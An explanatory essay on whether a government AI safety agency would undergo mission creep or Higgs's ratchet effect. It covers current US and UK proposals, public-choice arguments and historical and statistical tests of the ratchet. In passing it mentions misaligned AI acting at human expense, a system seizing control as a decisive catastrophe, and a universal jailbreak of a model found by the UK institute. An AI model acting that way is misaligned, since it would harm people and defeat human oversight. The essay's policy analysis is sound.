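# Mission creep and the ratchet effect in AI safety agencies

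## What is the worry about creating an AI safety agency?

Mission creep is the spread of an organisation's work beyond its original purpose. The ratchet effect is the American economic historian Robert Higgs's thesis that government grows in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back. Both ideas come from outside the debate about artificial intelligence (AI). They have entered it because Britain and the United States now have public bodies that test advanced models for catastrophic dangers, and because many people want something stronger. Someone can accept both the danger and the state's right to use force to prevent an AI catastrophe, but still object that an agency created for that purpose may do more harm than the purpose justifies.

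The objection applies to several current proposals. In September 2026, *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein 2026) proposed a new federal body alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency, and left open whether it should be weak or "extraordinarily powerful". In December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart 2026) asked Congress to create an expert agency. The Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) listed three more plans in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause development until a new cabinet agency is in place, Senator John Thune wants an office that can block a model's release, and the Treasury wants a body like FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers, under a Treasury official.

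A critic who grants the opening supposition still has to show that the agency will come to cover subjects, or keep powers, that the original danger could never have justified, and that the resulting harm will outweigh whatever the agency does to prevent a catastrophe. Nearly all of the published argument is about the first claim. The second needs its own support, because an agency that made extinction much less likely could waste a great deal of money on other things and still be worth having.

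Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) shows how a libertarian might grant the supposition. In chapter 4, Nozick argues that people may forbid conduct that only *might* violate their rights if it is risky enough, partly because a promise of damages afterwards doesn't relieve the fear that everyone lives with beforehand. But they must compensate anyone the ban puts at a disadvantage, such as an epileptic whom the law forbids to drive. A company whose model has some real chance of killing everyone looks like an easy case on this reasoning, since its potential victims never agreed to the risk and nobody would be left to collect damages. The argument supports stopping that risky act, but it doesn't support regulating hiring software. Someone who reasons this way will want a new justification for every task the agency adds, and so has more reason to object to mission creep than someone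 who thinks the state may regulate whatever it can usefully regulate.

Economists can reach the same starting point by weighing costs and benefits. In *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel warns against hasty rules and doubts most of the proposals then under discussion. But he writes that existential risks will probably need "special and potentially more aggressive solutions" than nearer-term risks do.

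### The danger and the bodies that would watch for it

Existential AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over the future. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) divides AI risk into misuse, where people use AI for dangerous ends, and misalignment, where AI systems act on their own at human expense. The division between decisive and accumulative risks matters more for an agency's boundaries. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes this division, though it finds the categories in this literature fairly subjective. A decisive catastrophe happens all at once, for instance when a system seizes control, while an accumulative one builds up from many smaller harms to political and economic life.

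An agency's mandate is the set of tasks and limits that a statute, an executive order or a minister gives it. A mandate concerned with decisive catastrophes gives officials a fairly short list of things to check. But if disinformation and lost jobs can add up to an existential risk, a mandate to address existential risk arguably covers almost any harm from AI without being stretched.

Most proposals aim to regulate frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, defined the models it covered partly by cost, and a newly trained model had to cost at least $100 million to qualify. Other rules set a threshold for the computing power used in training. If that threshold stays fixed, it will cover more models every year as computing gets cheaper, so an agency's scope can widen without any official deciding that it should.

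Much also depends on whether the agency can compel anyone. Britain's AI Safety Institute (the UK institute), founded in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, tests models by agreement with their developers. Gadinis recounts that it received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a general method for getting past a model's safeguards), and published the result. Its American counterpart (the US centre) is part of the Commerce Department. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026.

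A regulator can force companies to act. Thune's proposed office could stop a release, and the law can also take the milder step of requiring information. California makes the largest developers report serious incidents within 15 days. The European Union's AI Act has a reporting duty too, although the Institute for Law & AI, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, thinks its limits could let serious incidents go unreported. Companies can ignore a paper from an institute that drifts into studying political bias, but they have to change their models if a regulator with a veto over releases drifts the same way.

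### Two claims and four measures

Critics often conflate mission creep and the ratchet effect, but either can happen without the other. Mission creep concerns which subjects an agency covers, while the ratchet effect concerns whether powers recede after a crisis.

Suppose Congress sets up an office to check whether new models could help someone build a biological weapon, and gives it emergency power to halt releases for one year. If that power ends on time but, five years on, the staff also review hiring software for racial bias and tutoring software for political slant, the office has undergone mission creep without a ratchet effect. The ratchet effect could also occur on its own, if the staff only ever looked at biological weapons but Congress renewed the one-year power annually for two decades, long after better vaccines and screening had made the danger small.

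It helps to distinguish an agency's scope (the range of subjects it covers), power (what it can compel), size (its money and staff) and duration (how long it lasts). One can change without the others. For example, an agency may double its staff just to do its original job properly. A tiny office with a wide scope and a veto over releases could do more damage than a large laboratory that only publishes test results.

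Mission creep means that an agency's scope has grown beyond its founding mandate. It would be evidence against mission creep if the list of subjects the agency covers stayed the same or got shorter over years in which politicians or interest groups pressed for additions. A steady list proves little if nobody pressed. Drift is also hard to measure when the mandate is vague. If the statute specifies only "AI safety", a critic has almost no baseline for comparison.

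The ratchet effect is mainly a claim about power and size during retrenchment, the stage after a crisis when governments cut back emergency powers, staff or spending. It predicts that these cuts won't fully reverse the growth that came with the crisis. A full return to pre-crisis levels, or to where the earlier trend would have led, would count against it, as would a power that officials let expire when they could have renewed it. How long an agency lasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because some agencies were meant to be permanent.

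Nobody can run this test until the emergency is over, and it is hard to say what would count as the end of an AI emergency. Londono, a technology analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, expects that if the Trump administration abandons its light-touch approach, it will probably enact harsher rules once more powerful models arrive. On a chart, that would look just like a ratchet, but it is also what one would expect from officials doing their job while the danger rises. To tell the two apart, an observer needs a case in which the danger fell, or in which officials kept a power after their stated reason for it had gone.

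Some serious worries about an AI agency don't depend on the agency growing. Gadinis writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. A president could therefore abuse an agency's power to block releases on its first day, within its original mandate. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) raises a related concern about existing powers, arguing that few clear limits bind the government when it punishes AI companies and that constitutionally protected expression is at risk.

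### Who makes the forecast, and in what words

Much of the argument comes from public choice, which studies politics on the assumption that voters, politicians and officials respond to incentives as people do in markets. Its best-known account of bureaucracy is William Niskanen's, in which the head of a bureau seeks the largest budget its sponsor will grant.

Tabarrok is close to this tradition when he describes government action as the work of "thousands of personal welfare maximizers who are loosely aligned and constrained". He infers that governments will neglect a danger whose costs fall mostly abroad and after the next election, and will look after well-organised groups at home. His main example is the National Environmental Policy Act, a great victory for American environmentalists that, on his account, now has exemptions for oil and gas but none for solar or wind farms. The law still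 covers the environment, as intended, but it works against the goal of protecting it.

He comes nearest to mission creep in his account of a Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal read back to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, Altman's own remark that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, and went on: "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs." A fear of extinction had become a fear of unemployment before any agency existed to do the drifting. That is some evidence about legislators and none about agencies. (Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in the comments on Tabarrok's post that supporters of regulation know how often it misfires.)

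*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of short fictions circulating by July 2023, also describes misdirected rules. In one story, Alice, a safety researcher, has found worrying signs in a new model. She can't pursue them because the regulator won't approve the model until she fixes its trouble recognising people with facial tattoos or partly shaved heads, which violates the law's "equity clauses". In another, the regulator grants computing time to arms contractors and refuses it to a small group that wants to study how models work inside. A character says of the regulator, "You shouldn't expect it to even have goals; it has procedures," and explains that a coalition with incompatible aims created it.

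The equity clauses aren't mission creep in the strict sense, since Congress included them from the start. But they raise the same complaint, because a coalition broad enough to pass a safety law may also be broad enough to add unrelated goals to it, and the agency would then have those goals from the beginning. The story's scenes are meant as archetypes more than predictions, so they illustrate this possibility without showing how common it is. A similar post, *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world*, predicts that companies will pass off a more dangerous model as a slightly improved old one to avoid certifying it again, and cites Boeing's 737 MAX 8.

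The best forecast of mission creep comes from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published on Hyperdimensional while SB 1047 was pending, he imagined working at the Frontier Model Division that the bill, as it then stood, would have created. In his scenario, no catastrophes occur, so the staff have little to do besides file the companies' safety certificates, and the new agency has to prove its worth. Meanwhile, parents begin using AI to teach their children at home. This alarms teachers' unions and their allies in the legislature, and the Division oversees the models those parents use. Its staff re-examine the certificates and find them inadequate. The Division sends a stern letter, and perhaps issues a subpoena or files a lawsuit, and the grateful legislators give it wider authority and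 more staff.

Ball's story is strong because it doesn't need a villain. It rests on two assumptions he states, that AI will threaten the income of politically powerful groups over ten or twenty years and that regulators feel pressure from such groups. He writes that "regulation does not spin out of control on day one." He also identified a provision in SB 1047 that let the Division change at will the computing threshold for models that others had adapted from a frontier model. Legislators cut the Division from the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill the next month, so no one saw what the Division would have done. Ball's case remains a hypothetical with a plausible mechanism.

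The Competitive Enterprise Institute predicts both mission creep and persistence. In its June 2026 paper *Welcome to the Machine*, Clyde Wayne Crews Jr. attacked OpenAI's industrial policy proposals and predicted rules "that will be difficult or impossible to unwind". He objected in particular to a "global network of AI Institutes", and the institute's summary of the paper warns of censorship and surveillance "under the guise of safety". The institute's two-part *Misalignment by design*, published in September, goes further. Part one argues that political factions want to control AI, although they talk of regulating it. Part two treats subsidies as a form of regulation, arguing that a government that finances AI will "inevitably seek to shape" it.

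These papers fit the conditional objection poorly. Their main target is industrial policy and the welfare state, and safety bodies are a small part of it. They also hardly grant the objection's opening supposition, since the September series says that Washington should generally not regulate commercial AI. They rely on bad intent, whereas Ball's argument needs only ordinary incentives. Crews cites the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022, as a warning about speech. But the department abolished the board within four months, which is evidence against persistence.

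Other writers worry mostly that a bad arrangement will last. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, takes it as settled that national security agencies will take hold of frontier AI, and fears a "self-entrenching power concentration" if the public trusts them blindly. Ball has a similar fear, and told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that his big concern was locking in "some suboptimal dynamic".

Bate states the worry most plainly in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, an essay for the Brownstone Institute, a think tank known for its opposition to Covid lockdowns. He writes that "emergency framing is sticky" and expects fear of AI to bring permanent emergency control over computing, research and information. He mentions mission creep once, in passing. His evidence is the pandemic, in which he says emergency measures became long-term policy, but he doesn't name a measure that did so or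 compare it with the many that governments dropped. To explain why powers would persist, he says only that institutions rarely downgrade their own importance, though Higgs had worked out a much fuller explanation in 1987.

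## How does Higgs explain powers that outlast a crisis?

Bate's explanation, that institutions rarely downgrade their own importance, was already common among economists and political scientists when Robert Higgs took up the subject. Higgs (1985), in *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change*, agreed that it had merit, but he thought the self-interest of bureaus couldn't fully explain why a government can also come out of a crisis with new statutes, new court rulings and a public that expects more of it. He developed his own account in the book *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) and in essays over the next few decades.

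Higgs wants to explain the growth of government authority more than the growth of spending. A government that needs a bigger army can raise soldiers' pay until enough people enlist, or it can draft them. Either way it uses more resources, but only the draft gives it control over something it didn't control before. In his 1985 article, Higgs calls the first kind of growth "big government" and the second "Big Government". He later showed in *Government Growth* how far size can lag behind scope and power. The Social Security Act of 1935 immediately widened the government's scope and power but had no major effect on federal spending for another twenty years.

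### Five stages and the gap between two lines

Higgs draws the process as a line on a graph, with time along the bottom and the logarithm of an ideal index of government's true size up the side. The line rises gently (precrisis normality), climbs steeply (expansion), levels off (maturity), drops steeply (retrenchment) and then resumes its gentle rise (postcrisis normality). A second line continues the precrisis slope as if the crisis had never happened, and the ratchet is the distance between the two lines after the crisis.

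Suppose the index stands at 10 when a crisis begins, rises to 30, and falls back to 16 once the crisis is over. Suppose also that ordinary growth alone would have taken it to 12 by then. The ratchet is the gap of 4 between 16 and 12, since the other 2 points of the rise from 10 would have come anyway. The government in this example has given up 14 of the 20 points it gained, so a ratchet can occur even when a government makes large and sincere cuts.

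Higgs sets four conditions. Government has to grow sharply during the crisis, shrink substantially afterwards, stop shrinking before it reaches the old trend, and then grow fast enough to stay above that trend indefinitely. He calls the last condition critical, because if growth slowed after the crisis and the old trend eventually caught up, the episode would have been a temporary disturbance. In his diagram, the growth rate is the same before and after the crisis, so government stays a third larger than it would otherwise have been, reaching 32 when the old trend would have reached 24.

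Nobody can observe the 12 in the example. Higgs adds that ordinary growth might have slowed without crises to remove obstacles to it. He cites scholars who argued that wartime taxes got citizens used to the rates that later paid for the welfare state. If growth would have stopped at 11 without the crisis, the ratchet in the example would be 5.

### One war, five stages

Just before the First World War, American federal spending was less than 2 percent of national output, and most of the government's 402,000 civilian employees worked for the Post Office. Higgs gives these figures in an essay on war and federal power that the American Institute for Economic Research (2001) reprinted.

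The US government's powers grew very quickly during the First World War. Between 1916 and the end of 1917, Congress passed 22 statutes that let the president take control of private property for the war, according to *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024), a study for Congress's research service. The government drafted more than 2.8 million men, nationalized the railroads and the telephone system, and raised its revenue by nearly 400 percent in two fiscal years. When the mobilization was fully developed in 1918, more than 5,000 boards, committees and other agencies were running it, and people at the time called it "war socialism".

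The government also gave up many of its wartime powers. The draft ended with the armistice on 11 November 1918. By the end of 1920 the government had scrapped the Food Administration, the Railroad Administration, the War Industries Board and most of the other economic controls.

But the Espionage Act and the Trading with the Enemy Act stayed in force. Section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act let the president regulate or ban dealings in gold and foreign exchange with any foreign country, enemy or not, and President Wilson used it to stop unlicensed gold exports. In March 1933, in peacetime, President Roosevelt relied on the same act to close the banks. Congress expanded it during the 1930s to let presidents declare emergencies in peacetime and control domestic transactions as well. According to Casey and colleagues, it then became the main instrument of American sanctions policy in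 the Cold War. Congress did not restrict it until 1976 and 1977, after its committees discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years.

A power that disappears completely can still be easier to create the second time, and some of the powers that lapsed did come back. According to VoxEU, New Deal officials based their farm policies partly on those of the defunct Food Administration and modelled a youth employment scheme on the mobilization of the army. Congress revived the draft for the Second World War and again in 1948, and the Supreme Court's First World War ruling in favour of conscription still carries legal weight.

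Prohibition is evidence against the ratchet effect. It began as a wartime measure, when the Lever Act of 1917 banned the use of food in distilling spirits, according to a CNN Money review of Higgs's book (1987). It then became a constitutional amendment, which is about as entrenched as an American law can be, but the country still repealed it in 1933.

### Why retrenchment stops short

Higgs first explains why government power expands in a crisis. The public wants officials to act quickly, but few people know what officials should do, so officials have unusual freedom. They lose support as people notice a policy's burdens, and the financial burden is the easiest to notice, except perhaps for deaths. Governments are therefore tempted to command resources instead of raising taxes and buying them. Suppose a man would enlist for $100 a day, but the government drafts him for $30 (the figures are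 invented). The budget records $30, and he bears the other $70 himself.

This concealment explains why governments in a crisis extend their authority when they could spend more instead. Higgs didn't think it was enough to explain why they keep that authority, since citizens eventually learn what things cost. Still, a measure that looks free is easier to keep. Higgs cites the economist Murray Weidenbaum on government contracts, to which officials began attaching social and economic conditions during the New Deal and the Second World War. The practice continued for decades and needed no direct appropriation.

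Once the danger has passed, the people who gained from the emergency measures want to keep what they gained. Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, describes "iron triangles" made up of a government bureau, the legislative committees that oversee and fund it, and the private groups that benefit from its work. All three will fight harder to keep a benefit than they would have fought to get it. His 1985 article had raised the difficulty that an ambitious politician could make a name by exposing a wasteful programme, as Senator William Proxmire did with his Golden Fleece awards. If no politician does, Higgs suspects that most voters either approve of the programme or don't mind it much.

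The law also slows the rollback of emergency powers. Congress can pass a statute much more easily than it can repeal one, and a court ruling can remain a precedent after the dispute that produced it has ended. In 1916 Congress headed off a national rail strike by imposing what amounted to a pay rise on the railroads, and the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. In 1934 the Court cited that ruling as a precedent when it let Minnesota delay mortgage foreclosures during the Depression. Higgs argues that bureaucratic self-interest doesn't explain shifts like this one, because judges had no programme or clientele to protect.

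The public's beliefs are central to the theory. In *The Legacy of Robert Higgs*, Coyne quotes Higgs's definition of ideology as "a somewhat coherent, rather comprehensive belief system about social relations". Ideology matters before the crisis because people must already be disposed to turn to the government. During the economic crisis of the 1890s, President Grover Cleveland's administration believed in sound money and kept the gold standard, even though doing so badly damaged it politically. Higgs thinks the Progressive movement changed what American elites expected of government soon afterwards. His theory is therefore about the United States since then, and he never offered it as a law for all governments.

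The crisis then changes people's beliefs, and Coyne sets out three ways Higgs thought this happens. People who do well under the new arrangements come to approve of them. Officials get better at running the controls, so the controls become less irritating. And when the government drops some of its emergency measures, people stop worrying that it will take away all their freedoms. The third effect is a little perverse, since dropping some controls can help the others survive.

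Higgs compares the process to technological change. Manufacturers improve the techniques they use every day, while the alternatives stagnate. Similarly, officials who ration rubber for four years get better at rationing it, and hardly anyone learns how a market could have done the job. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, he quotes a biographer of Henry Stimson, the war secretary from 1940 to 1945, on the young men who served in wartime Washington. They returned to their law offices and classrooms with a taste for power, and some ran American foreign policy for decades.

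Ideological change is the most distinctive part of Higgs's theory and the hardest to test. He concedes that ideology tends to show up as a residual, meaning the political behaviour that self-interest can't explain. The theory risks circularity if it explains a power's survival by a change in opinion and then uses that survival as evidence of the change. To avoid this, Higgs proposed looking for independent evidence in speeches, hearings and private papers. For example, he suggested checking whether anyone who worked to take the country off gold in 1933 had appealed to the experience of the First World War. In the 1985 article, this was still a hypothesis, accompanied by a list of archives. He also allowed that a crisis could turn opinion against government, and left it to historians to find out which effect had been stronger.

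### The people who use the crisis

By 2009 Higgs had given self-interest a more central role in his explanation. He wrote that opportunists (officials, lobbyists and ideologues) create the ratchet effect, but only where the public already looks to government for rescue.

Higgs argues that in normal times the opportunists mostly block one another. They use the time to draft ambitious plans and get people used to hearing about them. One of his examples of such a plan is the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which he describes as mostly a collection of provisions the Justice Department had wanted for years. When a crisis comes, each group can get the measure it wants most if it stops objecting to everyone else's. The need to act quickly also favours the president and the few people he listens to.

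During maturity, the winners defend their programmes against critics, ask for larger budgets and become established. Retrenchment puts them on the defensive, and Higgs describes how they respond by redefining the threat or finding a new mission. The War Finance Corporation steered capital to essential industries during the First World War, then turned to financing exports and supporting farmers, and kept operating until the mid-1920s. The Emergency Fleet Corporation, which had built ships to carry supplies to Europe, became a government shipping line. Both agencies survived the end of the emergency through mission creep, so the two halves of the critics' forecast can be causally linked.

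Afterwards the managers write memoirs, and sympathetic writers draw lessons from their success.

Higgs also ranks what an opportunist can win, from least to most potent: new staff, policies, agencies, statutes and court decisions. President Nixon created a Federal Energy Office by executive order in 1973 to deal with the energy crisis. It was a statutory agency by 1974, and by 1977 there was a Department of Energy.

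The word "opportunist" prejudges people's motives and the merit of their proposals. Someone who spent years asking for better flood defences will also push hard for them after a flood, using a plan that already existed. Higgs himself wrote in 1985 that officials may act "for the noblest as well as the basest of motives", and Novak, who extended his theory in 2025, describes actors who mix moral argument with the pursuit of their own interests. If a proposal is older than the crisis, that shows only that somebody wanted it earlier, and it might still have been a good idea.

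### When one crisis runs into the next

Higgs's diagram treats each crisis separately for simplicity. Coyne and Hall dropped that assumption in *The Nuclear Ratchet* (2025), which applies the model to American nuclear weapons. As Hall and Yonk summarize the argument in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (2025), fear of Nazi Germany drove the effort to build the bomb, and fear of a nuclear-armed Soviet Union then drove the arsenal's growth. The paper calls such crises "compounded".

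In the invented example, a second crisis might arrive when the index had fallen from 30 only to 22. The index would then climb from 22, and nobody would find out whether it would otherwise have fallen to 16 or to 12. This makes a ratchet more likely to build up over time and harder to measure, because some of the 22 is left over from the old danger and some may be a reasonable response to the new one.

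Two governments can also keep each other's crises going. In a 2025 paper on American and Chinese foreign policy since the 1970s, Yonk and Alec Stamm argue that each country's expansion serves as a crisis for the other. Neither government then has much opportunity to retrench.

### An emergency without an armistice

In Higgs's model, retrenchment depends on people recognizing that the emergency is over. The fighting in World War I stopped on November 11, 1918, and Warren Harding campaigned for president in 1920 on a return to normalcy. Existential risk from AI may never have such a clear end. Each new frontier model could have a dangerous ability that earlier ones lacked, so even strong evidence that today's systems are safe would be weak evidence about next year's. The danger might end if researchers found a reliable way to control much more capable systems, or if governments stopped anyone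 from building them and could verify it. But people would probably argue for years about whether either had happened.

If Higgs's theory is right, an AI safety agency's emergency powers would be more likely to last because the original threat would remain, so officials would never have to look for a new one. They would also hold much of the evidence about whether the threat had shrunk. This would give them the advantage that Friedrich Hayek, whom Higgs cites, saw in entrenched bureaucrats who are also the recognized experts. A year without a serious incident would not show whether the powers were still needed, since the agency could credit its own work and critics could cite the same year as proof that there was nothing to prevent. A new model or a serious incident could also restart the agency's expansion before any cuts had gone far, much as the Cold War restarted government expansion after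 1945.

Higgs recommends that every emergency measure expire within about two years unless it wins approval again. The record of American sanctions law suggests that this won't achieve much if the person who holds the power can also renew it. Since 1976 presidents have had to renew each national emergency every year to keep it in force, and Casey and colleagues report that some experts regard the renewals as a formality. Of the 69 emergencies that presidents had declared under the 1977 sanctions law by January 2024, 39 were still in force, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

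However, the lack of an ending also makes it harder to say that a lasting power is unjustified. Higgs measures the ratchet against the level government would have reached without the crisis. That comparison makes sense once the crisis is over, but while the danger continues, it is better to compare with the level the danger now warrants. If the remaining danger in the invented example warranted a level of 15, only 1 of the 4 extra points would be excess, and if it warranted 20, the government would have cut back too far.

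Higgs runs into this problem in one of his examples. After the surrender of Germany and Japan in 1945, American commanders faced a possible fall in military spending from more than 40 percent of national output to about 1 percent. Higgs implies that their sudden concern about the Soviet Union was convenient. In a footnote he grants that the Soviets were a genuine threat to many Europeans and Asians, but he doubts how much they threatened the United States. A reader who thinks the threat was greater will see the commanders as doing their jobs. The history of the military budget can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how dangerous the Soviet Union was. People who disagree about the danger from AI will disagree about an AI agency in the same way.

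In Higgs's terms, a control that never recedes is an expansion stuck at maturity rather than a ratchet, because a ratchet requires a genuine retrenchment. So his clearest cases, wars that ended on a known date, are only indirect evidence about what governments do when the danger continues. The Cold War is a closer match, and governments did retreat during it. Hall and Yonk note that the drawdown of nuclear arsenals began in the mid-1960s, more than two decades before the Cold War ended, and Coyne and Hall partly credit ideology for restraint. The United States also stopped drafting people in 1973. The public can lose patience with a long emergency, at least when the losses are as visible as they were in Vietnam.

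Most of the costs of AI controls would be hard to see, since few voters will miss a model that came out six months late or never came out. On Higgs's reasoning, this should help the controls last. But he also holds that programmes survive when they concentrate benefits on a few people and spread the costs thinly, and that people who face concentrated losses will fight as hard as they can. An agency that blocked dangerous models would spread its benefits across everybody and concentrate its costs on a handful of very rich companies. Those companies would have every reason to press for cuts to the agency's powers, unless they found that the rules hurt their smaller rivals more and came to support the agency instead.

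The danger from AI may have no clear end like the armistice that ends a war, but a critic can partly avoid this problem by looking at individual powers. An order that holds back one model until its developer fixes a named flaw has a recognizable end. If officials kept the order in place after the fix, with no new reason, the critic could call that unjustified without first settling how likely AI is to kill everyone.

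## Does the historical record show a ratchet?

Higgs cared more about government powers than spending, but economists have mostly tested the ratchet effect on spending, because governments have kept annual accounts for two centuries. Nobody has kept a comparable record of what officials could order people to do. The spending tests are still useful because they cover many countries and show that a ratchet is much harder to find in real figures than the theory suggests.

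### How a test separates a ratchet from a trend

Comparing government spending only at the start and end of a period can't show whether crises caused it to rise. Suppose a hypothetical government's spending grows from 20 to 30 percent of national income over forty years that include five crises. The share could have risen by a quarter of a point every year regardless of the crises, or it could have jumped by four points in each crisis and fallen by two afterwards. The crises would account for none of the rise in the first case and all of it in the second.

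Economists therefore estimate separately how spending responds to bad times and to good times. When national income drops below its trend, the government's share usually rises, if only because the same budget is a larger part of a smaller total. When income rises above its trend, the share should fall. If the two responses are the same size, they cancel out over the years, and any remaining growth is a trend. If the rises are consistently bigger than the falls, there is a ratchet, and the difference roughly indicates how much growth it can explain.

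In 1998 the economist Goff found that shocks to American government spending between 1889 and 1995 were very persistent, particularly after 1930, and he took this as support for the ratchet. But cuts can persist too. Durevall and Henrekson (2010) point out in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure* that persistence explains growth only if upward shocks are larger or more frequent than downward ones, and Goff didn't test for that.

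### Two centuries of Swedish and British spending

Durevall and Henrekson used unusually long records, from 1800 to 2006 for Sweden and from 1830 to 2006 for the United Kingdom. They started from an idea that Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman proposed in 1961, before Higgs's book. Peacock and Wiseman had noticed that British government spending looked like a series of plateaus separated by wartime peaks. They suggested that people accept taxes in wartime that they would have refused in peacetime, and keep accepting them afterwards, so the government can pay for things it had long wanted.

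Spending as a share of national output (GDP) gives this idea some support after the First World War, when it stayed well above its old level in both Sweden and Britain. After the Second World War, Swedish spending grew so fast through the 1950s and 1960s that any lasting effect of the war can't be distinguished from the overall rise, and in Britain the effect is visible only if one ignores the trend that was already under way. Later crises fit the theory badly. Swedish spending peaked during economic crises in 1982 and 1993, and fell after each peak. It was 60 percent of GDP in 1980 and 54.3 percent in 2006.

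The nineteenth century doesn't fit either, since the share fell for most of it in both countries despite the wars. This is consistent with Higgs's view that a crisis has lasting effects only where people already look to the government for rescue.

Durevall and Henrekson also compared how spending responded to good and bad times. Between the world wars, British spending rose more in bad times than it fell in good ones, as the ratchet theory predicts. The Swedish estimate was in the same direction but could easily be due to chance, and both samples are tiny. The strongest result is from postwar Britain, where the asymmetry added close to 10 percentage points of GDP to spending between 1948 and 1984, about 70 percent of the total increase in spending over that period. But it came from rapid increases in good times, which is close to the opposite of expanding in an emergency and failing to shrink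 afterwards.

Durevall and Henrekson's other reason for doubting the ratchet is that income and spending moved together from 1920 to 2006, once they allowed for the numbers of children and old people. When the two have a stable relationship, a crisis can pull spending away from its usual relation to income, but spending tends to return over the following years. They conclude that the ratchet is not a general cause of the growth of government.

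### Recessions in 22 countries

Hercowitz and Strawczynski (2001), in *Cyclical Ratcheting in Government Spending*, got a more favourable result from a shorter period. They studied central government spending in 22 countries of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, from 1975 to 1998. Their equation, slightly simplified, is:

growth of spending's share of GDP = *a* + *b* × (output growth above average) + *c* × (output growth below average) + *d* × (last year's share)

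They estimated *b* at about −0.74 and *c* at about −1.77, adding the effects in the same year and the year after. So when output grew one point faster than normal, the government's share fell by 0.74 percent, and when output grew one point slower than normal, the share rose by 1.77 percent. The ratchet is the difference between the two, so one such year of each leaves the share 1.03 percent higher. For a government that spends 36 percent of GDP, this is less than 0.4 of a percentage point.

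The cumulative effect of these small gains levels off because *d* is negative, at about −0.42, which means that spending grows more slowly where it is already high. Hercowitz and Strawczynski estimate the ratchet's long-run effect at about 2 percent of GDP. Average spending in these countries rose from 27.4 to 35.9 percent of GDP between 1974 and 1998, so the ratchet could explain roughly a quarter of the rise.

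This is decent evidence that a ratchet exists and that it is modest. When Hercowitz and Strawczynski let the effect differ by country, it was positive in 16 of the 22 but statistically significant in only three, perhaps because 23 years contain few recessions. They expected weak governments to show a larger ratchet but found no sign of it. In the United States and Britain, the share was lower at the end of the period than in 1975. Ordinary recessions are also much milder than the wars and depressions that Higgs wrote about, so a critic could say that the study tests a related theory rather than his own.

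### Who governs during the crisis

Governments react differently to crises, so averages across countries may hide a good deal. In *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, Bjørnskov and Rode (2019) examined 69 countries between 1975 and 2015. They measured regulation as well as spending, which is closer to what Higgs had in mind. Crises of economic growth led to larger increases in both under left-wing governments. They also found "some evidence" that certain crisis policies tend to become permanent, whatever the ideology of later governments.

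Bjørnskov and Rode had used stronger wording three years earlier. *And Yet It Grows* (Bjørnskov and Rode, 2016), a working paper on 68 countries up to 2010, reported "clear evidence of policy ratchets in all policy areas". Anyone citing the study as evidence of a ratchet should use the later, weaker version.

According to a summary of *And Yet It Grows*, the ratchet arises because left-wing governments use a crisis to enlarge budgets and tighten regulation, and right-wing governments tend not to reverse these changes when they return to office. Rollback seems possible only during long periods of economic growth. That fits the Swedish figures, which fell between 1993 and 2006 while incomes were rising quickly.

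### Sweden without the wars

Sweden is also the basis of the best-known objection to Higgs. The economist Tyler Cowen noted that it stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet its government became one of the largest in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were already growing before 1914, and many grew quickly in the 1970s after a calm and prosperous decade. Cowen (2021), in *Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?*, argues instead that large organisations of any kind need good communications and coordination, which became available only in the late nineteenth century, so big government became possible at about the same time as big business.

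In a 2014 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that this objection had ended his decade-long belief in Higgs's theory, but that the Swedish budget figures restored it. Although Sweden was neutral in the Second World War, government's share of its economy rose by 25 percentage points, compared with 35 in the United States, so Sweden had been through a crisis too. Cowen replied in the comments that the wartime spike didn't move Sweden off its long-run trend. Caplan answered that the trend itself had steepened in the 1930s and that spending hadn't fallen all the way back after 1945. Another reader complained that the answer depended on where one started the trend line.

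Durevall and Henrekson's longer series partly supports each of them. They found no lasting effect of the Second World War in Sweden that they could distinguish from the general rise in spending, which supports Cowen. But Swedish spending stayed up after the First World War, in which Sweden was also neutral, so the country isn't a clear example of growth without crises.

Higgs joined the comments only to protest that nobody seemed to have read his work. He had already answered more fully in his essay for the Independent Institute. There he wrote that economists treat his hypothesis as one about spending "and nothing more", although he had always insisted that a study of government's growth must also consider its scope and power. He also objected that they reject it for not fitting every country in every period, as if a historical explanation had to be a law of nature.

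This is a fair reply to a critic who thinks Sweden refutes Higgs, since his theory is about the United States from the Progressive Era on. But Sweden is still relevant. If a rich country can build a large state mainly because its voters want one and its technology allows it, then the United States would probably have built a good part of its own state without the crises, and they would account for less of its growth than Higgs claims.

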